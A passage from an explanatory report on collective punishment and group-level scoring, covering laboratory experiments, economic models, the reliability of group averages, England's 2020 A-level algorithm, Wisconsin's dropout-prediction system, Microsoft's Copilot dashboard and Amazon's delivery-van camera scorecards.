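| Punishing everyone | 29.7% | 66.3% |

In groups with no punishment, about 34 per cent contributed. Collective punishment did not raise contributions when the group decided on it afterwards, and raised them most when the group had committed to it in advance. The benefit of commitment is well established in these data. The further gap between 49.7 and 66.3 per cent is less certain, although groups that committed to collective punishment did earn significantly more. Because the signals were so unreliable, groups that punished particular members often punished people who had contributed.

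The rule itself raised contributions, at least where half the group or more had voted for it. Cooperative people might be more likely to vote for the rule, but the random draw makes it possible to compare groups with the same number of votes, with and without the rule. Among groups where two of the four members had voted for it, 76 per cent contributed when the draw put it in force and 43 per cent when it did not. With three votes, the figures were 92 and 56 per cent. With only one vote, they were 55 and 44 per cent, a difference that could be chance.

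Members under the collective rule could not punish a particular colleague, so their compliance was not a result of peer policing. They complied because the rule made it in their interest to do so, as long as they expected the others to comply too. The groups that could commit to punishing individuals showed little interest in mutual policing. A group could commit to as many as twelve such punishments per round, one for each pairing of punisher and target, but no group ever committed to ten or more.

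### When nobody can know who lied

In *When everyone pays for the wrongdoings of a few*, Schild describes a larger project on dishonesty that he and his colleagues published in 2026. It consisted of six studies with 11,020 participants in Denmark, Britain and the United States, according to the abstract of *Testing the Effectiveness and Endorsement of Collective Punishment*. The researchers preregistered all six, recording their plans before they collected the data.

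Four of the studies used a task called the Mind Game. Participants privately wrote down a number, saw a random number on the screen, and earned money if they said the two matched. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but the researchers knew how many matches to expect by chance. Suppose the chance of a match were one in ten and 400 of 1,000 people claimed one. About 100 of those claims would be honest and about 300 would be lies. The threat of collective punishment reduced dishonesty by roughly 40 per cent, which in this example would leave about 180 lies.

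Schild notes that the reduction is about as large as other studies have found with individual punishment, though that compares different experiments. The two remaining studies surveyed people in Denmark during the Covid pandemic about whether the state should tighten restrictions on everyone if some people broke the rules, so they measured support for collective punishment, not its effect.

Policing cannot explain the fall in lying, because nobody could see anyone else's lies. In exploratory analyses, the threat had more effect on people who scored higher on emotionality, a personality trait. Schild suggests that the reason may be concern about harm to others or worry about bad outcomes. Concern about harm to others would fit the reluctance route.

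Xiao, Lilleholt and colleagues, in *The Promises and Perils of Collective Punishment*, found a simpler explanation for part of the effect. They gave 1,556 people the same kind of task. One group faced no punishment. They told a second group that everyone would lose money if the group's dishonesty exceeded a threshold, but the penalty was too small to outweigh what an individual gained by lying. They told a third only that dishonesty up to the same threshold was acceptable. The collective penalty reduced lying, but stating the acceptable level without a penalty reduced it even more. People evidently learn from a collective threat what others expect of them, and the penalty may weaken that message by leading them to calculate whether lying pays.

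Aarhus University's *Punishing the whole group* summarises another study of cheating, an online tax-reporting game with more than 700 people in Britain. Collective penalties again worked, reducing cheating more than individual penalties did. The players could not communicate, so they had little opportunity to police one another.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Who could spot an offender | Who set the rule | Effect of the collective penalty |
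|---|---|---|---|
| Chapkovski | The computer, when it inspected | The researcher | No gain in contributions |
| Duell and colleagues | Nobody reliably, though the total was exact | A member drawn at random, before contributions | 66% contributed, against about 34% with no punishment |
| Schild and colleagues | Nobody | The researchers | About 40% less dishonesty |
| Xiao and colleagues | Nobody | The researchers | Less dishonesty, but a stated norm did better |

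Most of the collective penalties that worked were used in settings where nobody could identify the offender. Duell and colleagues tested part of this explanation by also running groups with more accurate signals, where peer punishment solved the free-rider problem on its own. So poor evidence does undermine the punishment of individuals. Chapkovski's collective fines may have failed because his computer could find offenders, but this is an inference, since the two experiments also used different penalties and groups.

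The claim that groups accept a collective penalty because they chose it is also an inference. Duell and colleagues favour this view and contrast their results with a 1997 experiment by Nalbantian and Schotter, who imposed a similar penalty and saw contributions fall over time. But Duell and colleagues did not test an imposed penalty themselves. Unlike the other groups, members of their commitment groups both bound themselves and learned of the penalty before choosing, and the researchers say they cannot separate these effects. Advance notice alone does not seem enough, since Chapkovski's students knew the rule from the start. Nor does choice seem essential, since the Mind Game penalties reduced lying without it.

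The experiments also measured different things. Lying for money breaks a norm that almost everyone knows, but Chapkovski deliberately avoided moral language in his instructions and did not present the 11 tokens as a duty. If a collective threat works largely by making a norm clear, as Xiao and colleagues' comparison suggests, the norm was much less clear to his students. None of these experiments tested that directly, because none applied the same penalty to both tasks. The size of the penalty could instead explain the different results. Duell and colleagues' penalty of 20 tokens exceeded the 10 that a member saved by holding back, while Chapkovski's expected fine was less than half of what a student saved.

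Who imposes the penalty may also matter. Chapkovski describes an unpublished 2007 experiment by Eric Dickson that gave one of five group members the power to punish the others collectively. Cooperation improved slightly and briefly when the enforcer earned more as contributions rose, but fell when the enforcer's interests conflicted with the group's. That fits Rasmusen's worry about an outsider who profits when a team fails. Duell and colleagues object that Dickson had no comparison group without collective punishment, so his experiment cannot show how well it works.

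### What it costs to punish the innocent

Even a collective sanction that reduces offending may not be worth its cost. Dillbary and Miceli imagine that one of 200 people at a protest does $500 of damage and nobody knows who. The police could investigate, or they could collect $500 from all 200 people, $2,000 from each of 50 chosen at random, or $100,000 from one chosen at random. The culprit loses $500 on average under each of these three penalties, so by the usual economic analysis they deter equally well, and the police spend nothing on finding out who did it.

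Dillbary and Miceli aim to explain why group punishment is so attractive to enforcers who ignore the harm to innocent people, but they do not recommend it. Their calculation leaves out the possibility that wrongful punishment makes obeying the law less worthwhile, which they consider too remote to matter for most people. That is reasonable for a crowd that gathers once, but much less so for a team that gets a score every month, because its members soon learn whether good conduct protects them.

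If an enforcer punishes n people and the culprit is among them with probability p, an average of n − p are innocent. With ten people and a 70 per cent probability, that is 9.3. When the harm to innocent people is counted, Dillbary and Miceli find that the enforcer should punish fewer people more heavily, until either one suspect remains or the penalty reaches its upper limit. Group punishment remains the best choice only if the penalty reaches its limit first. Employers may reach that limit early, because a firm that can withhold a bonus but cannot fine its staff can do little to increase the penalty on one person.

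Miceli's simpler model allows a comparison between punishing the whole group and investigating. Let B be the benefit of punishing the offender and k the cost of punishing one innocent person. Punishing a whole group of n people is worth B − (n − 1)k. Investigating and punishing one suspect is worth pB − (1 − p)k − c, where p is now the chance that the suspect is the offender and c is the cost of the investigation.

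Suppose a team has five members, the benefit of punishing the culprit (B) is 10, and an investigation costs 3 and is right 80 per cent of the time. If the harm of punishing an innocent member (k) is 1, punishing everyone is worth 6 and investigating is worth 4.8. If k is 3, punishing everyone is worth −2 and investigating is worth 4.4. Investigating is also worth more when it costs less, rising to 7.8 if it costs nothing and k is 1. An employer whose software already records who did what therefore has less to gain by punishing the whole team.

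The model represents peer policing as q, the chance that members will hand over the offender when the authority threatens to punish them all. The value of the threat is B − (1 − q)(n − 1)k. When k is 3, a q of 0.6 raises that value from −2 to 5.2, which again exceeds the value of investigating. So when punishing innocent members does a lot of harm, the economic case for threatening everyone can depend on how often members hand over the offender. The experiments did not measure how often they do. In Chapkovski's experiment, a computer found offenders at no cost. In Duell and colleagues' experiment, members had only unreliable signals and nobody to report to, and in the Mind Game nobody could observe an offence.

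## How much does a group's score say about one member?

An authority that cannot see who broke a rule may have only the group's score to go on, and may wrongly treat it as evidence about every member. Statisticians call this the ecological fallacy, which means inferring something about an individual from a figure that holds only for the group. Suppose the five pupils in one class score 40, 40, 40, 40 and 100 on a test, while all five pupils in another class score 50. The first class has the higher average, 52 against 50, but four of its five pupils did worse than everyone in the other class.

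Group averages can also mislead about how two things are related among individuals. Suppose two schools have 100 pupils each. In the first, 10 pupils have a tutor and score 50, and the other 90 score 60. In the second, 50 pupils have a tutor and score 70, and the other 50 score 80. Tutored pupils score 10 points lower than the rest in both schools, perhaps because parents hire tutors for children who are struggling. But the school averages are 59 and 75, so someone who saw only those averages and how many pupils had tutors might conclude that tutored pupils score higher.

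### How reliable is a group average?

Group averages differ partly because the groups really differ and partly by chance, such as when a group has a few unusual members or a bad day. Let B be the variance of the groups' true averages and W the variance among the members of one group. The chance part of an average over n members has variance W/n. Reliability is the share of the variation in group scores that comes from real differences between groups, so it equals B/(B + W/n).

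Suppose a test has an overall mean of 100, a between-group variance (B) of 22.5 and a within-group variance (W) of 202.5. With five members in each group, W/n is 40.5 and the reliability of a group's average is 22.5/(22.5 + 40.5), or about 0.36, so nearly two-thirds of the variation between group averages is chance. The reliability rises to about 0.77 with 30 members and about 0.97 with 300. With ten people, the default minimum in Microsoft's dashboard, it would be only 0.53 with these variances.

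A reliable group average can still give very little information about one member. The variance between groups is 22.5 and the variance within them is 202.5, so even a perfectly measured group average explains only a tenth of the total variance of 225. Suppose a group's true average is 104.7, one standard deviation above the mean for groups. If scores follow a bell curve, 37 per cent of its members still score below 100, and a member picked at random would outscore someone picked at random from an average group only 59 per cent of the time. Enlarging the group doesn't help, because it makes the average more precise without reducing the spread among members.

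### Why small groups fill both ends of a ranking

| Members in each group | Reliability | Share of groups averaging above 110 | Best estimate of the true average of a group that scores 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 | 10.4% | 103.6 |
| 30 | 0.77 | 3.2% | 107.7 |
| 300 | 0.97 | 1.9% | 109.7 |

In a league table of 300 groups, 100 of each size, about 15 would average above 110, and about ten of those would have only five members. The same would happen below 90. The small groups would be no better or worse than the large ones, but their averages would vary more. An official who copied the methods of the top groups and sent warnings to the bottom ones would mostly be dealing with small groups in both cases. Many of the warned groups would improve the next year by chance, and the official might well credit the warning.

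The usual remedy is to shrink each score towards the overall mean in proportion to its unreliability. The estimate is the overall mean plus the reliability times the group's distance from that mean. If the overall mean is 100 and the reliability for a group of five is 0.36, a group of five that scores 110 gets an estimate of about 103.6. Shrunken scores are more accurate on average, but an excellent small group will look ordinary until it has several years of results.

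Shrinking also weakens the incentive to work. If one member of a team of five raises her own score by 10 points, the team's average rises by 2 and its shrunken score by only about 0.7. In a group of 300, the same improvement raises the shrunken score by only 0.03. At any group size, an employer will struggle to get an average that is both accurate and responsive to each member's effort.

### England's A-level grades in 2020

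Ofqual's technical report on the statistical model behind the 2020 grades, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, uses the example of a school with 35 pupils taking a subject. Over the previous three years, the school had received 89 grades in that subject, including six A*s (6.7 per cent) and four fails.

The exam boards then checked whether the 2020 class was stronger than earlier ones. They sorted earlier pupils across the country into ten bands by their results in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, and recorded each band's A-level grades. If the school's pupils had matched this national pattern, 5.2 per cent of the earlier pupils and 6.5 per cent of the 2020 class would have got an A*. The boards scaled down the difference because they did not have GCSE records for everyone, and added the remaining 1.2 points to the school's past A* rate.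 This gave a forecast of 7.9 per cent, so in a class of 35 the three pupils whom the teachers ranked highest were given A*s. The forecast also included about 3 per cent of fails, so the pupil ranked last was given a fail. A final national adjustment to the grade boundaries could change the grades of pupils close to one.

Ofqual stressed that a pupil's own GCSE results did not dictate the grade. The calculation used them only as part of the class's average strength, so it distinguished one pupil from another only by the teachers' ranking, which does not show how far apart two pupils are.

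Ofqual's best argument for the model was fairness between schools. Some teachers had graded more generously than others, and without a correction pupils of strict teachers would have lost university places to pupils who were no better. Ofqual also tested the model by using it to "predict" the 2019 results. It gave exactly the right grade to 68 per cent of candidates in history, the most accurate subject, but only 27 per cent in Italian. It was within one grade for 99 and 75 per cent respectively. Ofqual considered this broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary exam marking. However, the test assumed that the ranking of pupils was correct, which nobody could check in 2020, so the true accuracy was probably lower.

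#### Small classes

The model treated small classes according to a combined size, the harmonic mean of the number of pupils in 2020 and the number in the past data. This average is closer to the smaller number. A class of six with 30 past pupils had a combined size of 2/(1/6 + 1/30) = 10. At a combined size of five or below, pupils received their teachers' grades. Above 15, grades came from the model alone. In between, the weight shifted gradually from the teachers' grades to the model's, so at 10 each counted for half.

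In a technical note for Ofqual on the lower limit, Mike Cresswell argued that with five pupils or fewer no statistical test could show that a teacher had been biased. Suppose all five of a teacher's grades were higher than the model's. If the differences were due to chance, each grade would be as likely to be higher as lower, and all five would differ in the same direction in 2 cases out of 32, or 6 per cent. Statisticians usually want that figure to be below 5 per cent.

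Cresswell's argument is sound for one class at a time. But across thousands of small classes, Ofqual expected teachers to be generous, so it foresaw that trusting them would raise results in subjects with many small classes. It could have cancelled the rise by marking everyone down slightly, but that would have penalised pupils in large classes for generosity shown to others. It let overall results rise instead.

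Ofqual had also considered a smoother rule, which gave the model a weight of n/(n + 6), where n is the combined size. This is shrinkage again, with the teachers' grades in place of the overall mean. The reliability formula has the same form, since dividing it through by B gives n/(n + W/B), or n/(n + 9) in the worked example. Ofqual rejected the rule because it wanted the statistics alone to settle the larger classes, and the teachers' grades would always have kept some weight. Even at a combined size of 30, they would have kept a sixth.

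#### Who lost and who gained

The model lowered nearly 40 per cent of A-level grades, or roughly 281,000. Most of these fell by one grade, but about 25,000 fell by two or more. The model raised 2.2 per cent of grades.

The small-class rule favoured subjects with many small classes. About 70 per cent of the schools and colleges offering German had few enough pupils to receive the teachers' grades unchanged, and the share of German grades at A or above rose by 13.3 percentage points on 2019. In music, which had a similar proportion of small entries, the share rose by 16.5 points. In sociology, where only 11 per cent of schools and colleges had such small entries, it rose by 0.2 points.

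At independent schools, which charge fees, the share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 points, from 43.9 to 48.6 per cent. At sixth-form and further-education colleges, which often teach large classes, it rose by 0.3 points, from 20.5 to 20.8 per cent. Class size probably explains much of this gap, although Ofqual attributed the differences to the variation it sees in any year. At ordinary comprehensive schools the share rose by only 2.0 points, but from 19.8 per cent, so the proportional increase was about 10 per cent, close to the 11 per cent at independent schools and well above the increase at colleges.

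Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) compared teachers' grades with the final grades and found that the model's adjustments were of similar size across social groups. The reductions were larger for better-off pupils at A and A*, and larger for worse-off pupils at lower grades. A pupil could still have a valid complaint about their own grade, because adjustments can be similar across groups and wrong for an individual.

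According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), every pupil received the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's after the withdrawal. The few whom the model had raised kept their gains. But this also restored the generous grading that Ofqual had tried to remove, and pupils of strict teachers got no correction.

### Choosing whom to help in Wisconsin

Group data are much more useful for sharing out help. The best evidence comes from Wisconsin, whose education department ran an AI-based Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) from 2012 to 2023. In the years before high school, its machine-learning models used more than 40 facts about each pupil to estimate the pupil's chance of graduating on time. The pupils with the lowest estimates, about 11 per cent, were labelled "high risk", and the department recommended that schools attend to them first.

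Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, examined about 215,000 pupils. The scores sorted them well, with nearly 97 per cent of the low-risk pupils graduating on time, against fewer than 70 per cent of the high-risk ones. It is less clear whether the labels helped anybody. By comparing similar pupils just on either side of the cut-off, the researchers estimated that the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by about 5 percentage points, with a plausible range of −2 to 12. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that schools had no set instructions for acting on a score and that nobody systematically recorded what help pupils got.

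Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores at all. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as a school's size or average maths score and a district's median income. They tested both on about 40,000 pupils who were not in the training data. Of the 11 per cent whom the full model rated most at risk, 61 per cent graduated on time, compared with 68 per cent for the model without individual data.

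The researchers argue that this seven-point gap makes no difference to how many more pupils would graduate. If help adds 5 points to the chance of graduating for anyone who is not already very likely to graduate, then giving it to 4,400 pupils produces 220 extra graduates whichever list the state uses. The conclusion depends on that assumption. If help instead enables a fixed share of those who would otherwise fail to graduate to do so, the full model's list would produce about a fifth more extra graduates, because 39 per cent of its pupils would otherwise fail, against 32 per cent on the school-based list. The researchers found no sign that the effect varied between kinds of pupil, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule it out. They also point out that the pupils on the school-based list had better attendance and test scores, and so may have been easier to help.

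Targeting by school has other advantages. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of its dropouts, and remedies such as smaller classes or better buildings can only be applied to a whole school. Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a news site, that school and district data offered a "much more actionable way" of improving graduation rates. Targeting schools also avoids labelling individual pupils. Kennise Perry, a former Wisconsin pupil quoted in The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), said of the high-risk listings that "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them."

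Individual scores could also distort the order in which pupils got help. Among pupils whose real chance of graduating was 80 per cent, DEWS gave white pupils scores of around 0.35 and other pupils scores closer to 0.6. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would have reached the white pupils before the others, although their need was equal.

The main drawback of targeting by school is that it can miss struggling pupils at good schools. In the test, 10 per cent of pupils were not on the school-based list even though the full model gave them a less than 90 per cent chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues reply that good schools have more staff time for these pupils. This is plausible, but they did not measure it.

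### When is individual prediction worth its cost?

Wisconsin's result depends on how much its schools differ from one another. Most high-risk pupils there are in poor, segregated urban districts, and Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying their findings to places with a different make-up, such as New York City. The worked example with the test scores shows why, because its groups differ only modestly. The lowest-scoring tenth of groups would average about 92, while the lowest-scoring tenth of people would average about 74, so a planner who helped by group would miss most of those furthest behind.

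Ali Shirali, Rediet Abebe and Moritz Hardt turned this into a general theory. According to *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), which extends their model, choosing individuals works better than choosing whole units, such as schools, only when inequality between the units is low and the budget is high.

An example simpler than their model shows how both conditions can matter. Two schools have 100 pupils each, and 110 of the 200 need help, which costs £1,000 per pupil. A planner can help everyone in the needier school and then as many pupils as possible in the other. Or she can first score all 200 pupils at £300 each, £60,000 in total, and then help only those in need. The example assumes that the scores are perfect, which favours the second option.

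| Pupils in need who get help | Budget of £100,000 | Budget of £160,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 95 in need at one school, 15 at the other: help by school | 95 | 104 |
| 95 in need at one school, 15 at the other: score first | 40 | 100 |
| 55 in need at each school: help by school | 55 | 88 |
| 55 in need at each school: score first | 40 | 100 |

Scoring uses up most of the small budget. With the larger budget, scoring is worth the money if need is evenly spread, because helping a whole school would then waste nearly half the help. If need is concentrated, helping the needier school wastes very little, so scores can't improve much on it. This pattern doesn't hold at every budget, since at £170,000 scoring would reach all 110 pupils whether need is spread out or concentrated. A state that already holds its pupils' records would also pay far less than £300 per pupil. In Wisconsin, the stronger argument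 against individual scores is that they seem to add little.

Accurate individual prediction can also take time. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) models a planner who can help people now or wait for better information about who needs it, and finds that high inequality or a large budget can make waiting a mistake. Perdomo and colleagues note that the state could use facts about schools and districts to direct help from the day children enrol, whereas early warning systems typically begin when pupils are about ten or eleven.

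### Directing help and judging people

The two uses differ in what happens to a member who is unlike the group. If a struggling school gets extra tutors, some of their time will go to pupils who would have graduated anyway, which wastes a few hours. If a school's record caps its pupils' grades, an unusually able pupil loses a university place and cannot get it back by working harder. If a team is large enough for its average to be reliable, a firm can reasonably use a low average to decide where to send a trainer, but not to justify a warning on one employee's file.

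Giving help by group misses people in need outside the chosen groups, so such a scheme needs a way for a teacher or pupil to ask for help directly. A group score can also prompt a closer look. In 2020 the exam boards could have used the forecasts to decide which schools to question about generous grades, but not to tell which pupils' grades were wrong.

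## What have team scores done in workplaces run on analytics?

Office software and vehicle cameras now give employers the individual records that the employer in Holmström's model lacked. Employers can still choose to look only at team-level data, an approach Microsoft's office software moved towards. Or they can add up the individual records and hold the whole group responsible for the total, as Amazon does with the companies that deliver its parcels.

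### Microsoft removes the names

Microsoft released Productivity Score in October 2020 as part of Microsoft 365, its package of office software. It calculated the score from usage records using simple arithmetic. Each customer organisation could earn up to 100 points in each of eight categories, for a maximum of 800. Five categories covered what staff did: communication, meetings, content collaboration, teamwork and mobility. The other three covered network connections, devices and the health of the apps, so up to 300 points had little to do with how people worked.

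Silicon UK reported that managers could also see, by default, how much individual employees took part in group chats, sent emails and worked on shared documents. Critics called this surveillance. On 1 December 2020 Microsoft announced that it was removing the user names shown next to each person's actions over a 28-day period. *Microsoft Pulls Productivity Score Feature After Privacy Concerns* (Mackie, 2020) reported that the feature had been available for about a month.

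Microsoft said that the product "was never designed to score individual users". The total score did not rate individuals, but a manager who could look up a colleague's emails and chats had little need for a personal score. After the change, customers saw the five categories about staff only as figures for the whole organisation. Microsoft still had to process individual records to produce those figures, so the change limited what customers could see.

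Microsoft soon brought back figures for smaller groups. In 2022 it replaced Productivity Score with Adoption Score and repeated its promise that nobody could use the product to look up an individual (Mackie, 2022, *Microsoft Adoption Score Product Replaces Productivity Score*). That October, *Introducing new capabilities in Adoption Score for IT admins and adoption specialists* (Bell, 2022) announced that administrators could compare departments, countries and cities, provided that each group had at least ten users. Administrators could also send staff prompts inside Word or Outlook, suggesting features they were not using. The software chose the recipients without identifying them to the administrator, so a low score could affect what an employee saw on her screen even though no manager learned her name.

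### How small may a team be?

The Copilot dashboard introduced at the start applies the same approach to Microsoft's AI assistant. Its main figure is the share of licensed employees who are "active", meaning they have performed at least one Copilot action in the past 28 days. Someone who asks for one email summary in that time counts as much as someone who uses the assistant all day, though other pages of the dashboard show how often people use it and how many return.

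At first only senior people saw this. In organisations with at least 2,500 accounts, where most staff report to the same chief executive, Microsoft automatically gave access to leaders in the top three levels who had a large part of the organisation under them, and they could delegate that access. In October 2025 Microsoft began extending it to ordinary managers. According to Microsoft's *Manager insights now in Viva Insights web app* (2025), managers with ten or more team members would get a view of their own team unless administrators switched it off.

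Meanwhile, in April 2024, Microsoft cut the default minimum size of the groups managers could see from 25 people to ten, and dropped the minimum for company-wide totals (*Minimum group size update for Copilot Dashboard*, 2024). In July 2026 it began to remove a licence requirement that had kept some managers out of the dashboard. The changes did not restore names, but they let more managers see figures for smaller groups.

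Microsoft's *Configure manager settings* describes two separate limits. The minimum team size decides which managers get access, while the minimum group size hides figures about small groups. Both can be as low as five, and the team count includes the manager. At the lowest setting, a manager may see one figure for herself and four other people. She knows whether she used Copilot, so if the dashboard shows 60 per cent of the team as active and she is active, exactly two of the other four are. In December 2021 a Microsoft employee, Caddes, explained on the company's forum that manager views required ten employees to protect privacy, and ten is still the default.

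A minimum size also gives little protection against subtraction. Suppose a team of ten has six active users, one person leaves and nobody else changes their habits. If the share falls to 56 per cent, the person who left was active, and if it rises to 67 per cent, she was not. Totals can expose small groups in the same way. Microsoft's totals for usage by app include groups that are too small to be shown. Suppose a department has teams of twelve, ten and four, and 15 of the 26 people use Copilot in Word. If the two larger teams account for eight and five of them, two people in the hidden team must use it.

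Microsoft also gives a few people more detailed data. In October, Microsoft (2025) announced that dashboard users with company-wide access would be able to download six months of weekly Copilot figures for each user, without identifying details. An analyst who knew which three weeks a colleague had been on leave might still be able to find her row.

### What Benchmarks compares

The Benchmarks feature, which Microsoft also began rolling out in October 2025, compares a team with the role-weighted expected figure explained at the start. That figure was 62 per cent for a team of six salespeople and four engineers. At the same company-wide rates, it is 74 per cent for a team of two salespeople and eight engineers. If 70 per cent of each team is active, the first team is eight percentage points above its expected figure and the second is four below.

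This is fairer than ranking the raw scores, which would reward a manager for having many engineers. But the adjustment covers only job function, region and whether people are managers. Two salespeople with the same job title may have different uses for an AI assistant, and the calculation treats that as a difference between their teams.

The comparison is also relative, because the company-wide rates come from the same teams. If those rates include everyone, the gaps between actual and expected use cancel out when weighted by team size, so whenever one team is above expectation, another must be below it. If every team doubled its Copilot use, every expected figure would double too. A manager who wants to be above expectation therefore has a reason to keep pushing for more use after it has stopped helping anyone.

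For a team of ten, much of the gap may be luck. If each salesperson has a 50 per cent chance of being active and each engineer an 80 per cent chance, the share of the team that is active will typically vary by about 15 points either way, so a gap of eight points is very weak evidence about the manager.

Microsoft attaches no reward or penalty to these figures, though an employer may write them into a manager's appraisal. Administrators control who sees the dashboard, set the minimum group size and can exclude particular employees from the figures for legal, compliance or ethical reasons. Microsoft restricts Benchmarks to customers with at least 50 Copilot licences (*Broader access to M365 Copilot Chat insights*, 2025). Companies can also compare themselves with the top 10 or 25 per cent of similar companies. To protect those companies, Microsoft includes at least 20 in each comparison and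 approximates their data.

### A false alarm in an Amazon van

Amazon relies on thousands of small companies, which it calls Delivery Service Partners, to deliver parcels. Amazon pays these companies, and they employ the drivers. In 2021 it started putting four-lens AI cameras made by Netradyne in the vans. The cameras log "events" when their software detects apparently unsafe driving. Vice's *Amazon’s AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn’t Make* (2021) draws on interviews with drivers in several states and the owner of a delivery company, and on internal documents that set out how events counted.

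| Type of event | What counted | Limit for the top rating, "fantastic" |
|---|---|---|
| Following distance | Being 0.6 seconds or less behind the vehicle in front | 5 events per 100 trips |
| Signs and signals | Not stopping fully at a stop sign, an illegal U-turn, or running a red light, which counted as ten stop-sign events | 50 events per 100 trips |
| Distraction | Looking down, looking at a phone or talking on one | Fewer than 5 events per 100 routes |

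Amazon rated each driver every week, from "fantastic" down to "poor", and combined the drivers' scores into a scorecard for their company. Safety and compliance made up 40 per cent of the scorecard. One owner said that Amazon paid companies with a "fantastic" score an extra 15 cents a package, so it was measuring individuals but rewarding the group.

Suppose a company has 20 drivers who each work five days a week, making 100 trips in total. Its drivers have followed other vehicles too closely four times that week. Then two cars cut in front of another driver, whose camera logs two more events, bringing the total to six, one above the limit. If the company's overall rating drops as a result and it delivered 20,000 packages that week, it loses $3,000, even though the driver who triggered the loss did nothing wrong. A driver in Los Angeles told Vice that his camera often logged an event when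 a car cut him off.

The owner can then pass the loss on to drivers. In messages that a driver posted on Reddit, an owner complained that someone on the team had driven without a seat belt, said that it would cost several thousand dollars, and warned that anyone with a single Netradyne event would lose their incentive pay. The seat-belt violations may have been real, but under this rule drivers would also lose pay over false alarms. Drivers also said they were marked as distracted when they checked a mirror, and as missing a stop sign when they had stopped further on to see round a bush. Some began stopping twice, once for the camera and once to look at the road.

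Levinson's account of employers fits this case fairly well, because the owner can see which drivers triggered the events and has some power over those drivers. The case is evidence that a penalty on a company can turn into a penalty on individuals, based on the same faulty record. It is not evidence that group penalties produce peer policing, because the pressure that drivers described came from their bosses, not from one another.

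At some companies, drivers responded to the scheme by hiding their behaviour instead. A driver in Kentucky said that most of his colleagues covered their cameras with stickers and that managers, who mainly wanted the packages delivered, didn't ask about it. Theorists of collective sanctions worry about groups hiding offences together in this way, although the drivers also wanted to escape an annoying voice.

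### Who can correct the score?

Amazon told the Washington Examiner that the contractors decide whether to reward safe driving, so a driver's incentives may change but base pay never would. It also said a contractor can appeal an event and have it removed from the scorecard. Vice reported that, according to Amazon, employees review every appealed event by hand. Four drivers and an owner said appeals were impossible in most circumstances, and the owner thought appealing was futile because there were so many events and the odds of success were low.

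With a threshold, the owner's financial reason to appeal a false alarm depends on the team's total. In the example, removing one false alarm brings the total back to five and may save the $3,000. If the total were twelve, removing one would change nothing on that measure, and the owner would have little financial reason to appeal even if the event were plainly false. The event would still be on the driver's own record, and he depends on an employer whose interest in correcting it is different from his.

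Rasmusen's worry about an outsider who profits from failure also applies to Amazon. It sets the target, chooses the measuring system and reviews the appeals, and it keeps the extra 15 cents whenever a company falls short. The worry has limits, because crashes cost Amazon money too and it needs contractors who stay in business. But an owner cannot tell from the scorecard whether a strict reading of a video is meant to improve road safety or to save Amazon money.

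#### Did the cameras make driving safer?

Amazon said in 2021 that since the pilot installation accidents had fallen by 48 per cent, sign and signal violations by 77 per cent and distracted driving by 75 per cent. Taken at face value, these are large benefits, and a driver who hates the camera may still be safer with it. The accident figure is the most useful, because putting a sticker over the lens can hide a violation but cannot prevent a crash. The falls in violations are harder to interpret, because the counts came from cameras that drivers had learned to evade.

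Amazon compared one period with another, so its results do not show what would have happened in similar vans without cameras, or with cameras but no scorecard. The spoken alerts alone may have produced much of the improvement. Amazon has since reported, in a release reproduced as *Amazon Invests Another $1.9 Billion in Delivery Service Partner Program* (2026), that serious vehicle crashes fell by more than 23 per cent across its network last year. It had invested more than $543 million in safety programmes and technology since 2022, so the cameras are only one possible cause.

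#### Evidence from the labour-board case

Better evidence about the pressure on contractors comes from a legal dispute over Battle-Tested Strategies, a delivery company in Palmdale, California. Eidelson (2026), in *What Trump Delivered for Amazon*, used freedom-of-information requests to get thousands of pages of Amazon records that the US government had obtained for the case. The records show that Amazon tracked drivers' progress, marked in red where it thought they had lingered too long, and showed each delivery company's owner which employees it rated worst. Because these are Amazon's own records, they don't depend on the memories of unhappy drivers. They establish what owners could see, but not how each owner used it.

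The same company also faced a group penalty that did not involve AI. In February 2023 Amazon told the company's owner, Johnathon Ervin, that it was cutting the payment per package because fewer than 95 per cent of his staff had followed the uniform rules for several weeks. In a company of 30 people, two people out of uniform are enough to bring compliance below 95 per cent, so they could lower what the company earned on everybody's deliveries. Ervin replied that he believed Amazon was targeting him. Amazon later ended the contract, and says it did so for repeated safety violations, including the use of vans with faulty brakes.

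Vendors' products suggest that contractors still pass these scores down to drivers. Hera's *Amazon DSP Performance Tracking Software* advertises a tool that turns the weekly scorecard and Netradyne files into a score for every driver. DRIVR, another vendor, sells weekly driver cards and tells owners that these can help them avoid losing bonus money. This advertising doesn't show how many owners buy such tools or whether they work. Rosenblum (2026) wrote in November that Netradyne cameras still watch drivers continually, though his article, *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell's "1984" Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans*, is an opinion piece that supports the drivers.

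The dispute could have partly settled who answers for the drivers' treatment. ABC News' *US labor regulator says Amazon is a joint employer* reported that in August 2024, prosecutors at the National Labor Relations Board concluded that Amazon was a joint employer of the Palmdale drivers with Ervin's company. The board's new general counsel settled the case in 2026. FreightWaves' *Amazon scores big win at NLRB* reports that the judge who approved the settlement noted its clause disclaiming joint-employer status, and that the Teamsters union has asked to appeal. For now, Amazon makes the scores without having accepted an employer's duties to the drivers.

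### Rankings of AI use

Amazon, Meta and other companies also ranked their staff's use of AI in 2025 and 2026. Employees padded their usage to look busier, and the companies withdrew the rankings. Meta's ranking listed individuals by how many tokens (the units of text by which AI companies measure use) they had used. Someone who padded her count moved herself up the list and kept the whole benefit, whereas free-riding arises when a group shares the benefit of each member's work. Like the medical-device company's personal quota of 200 queries, the episode is therefore evidence about individual measures, not team scores.

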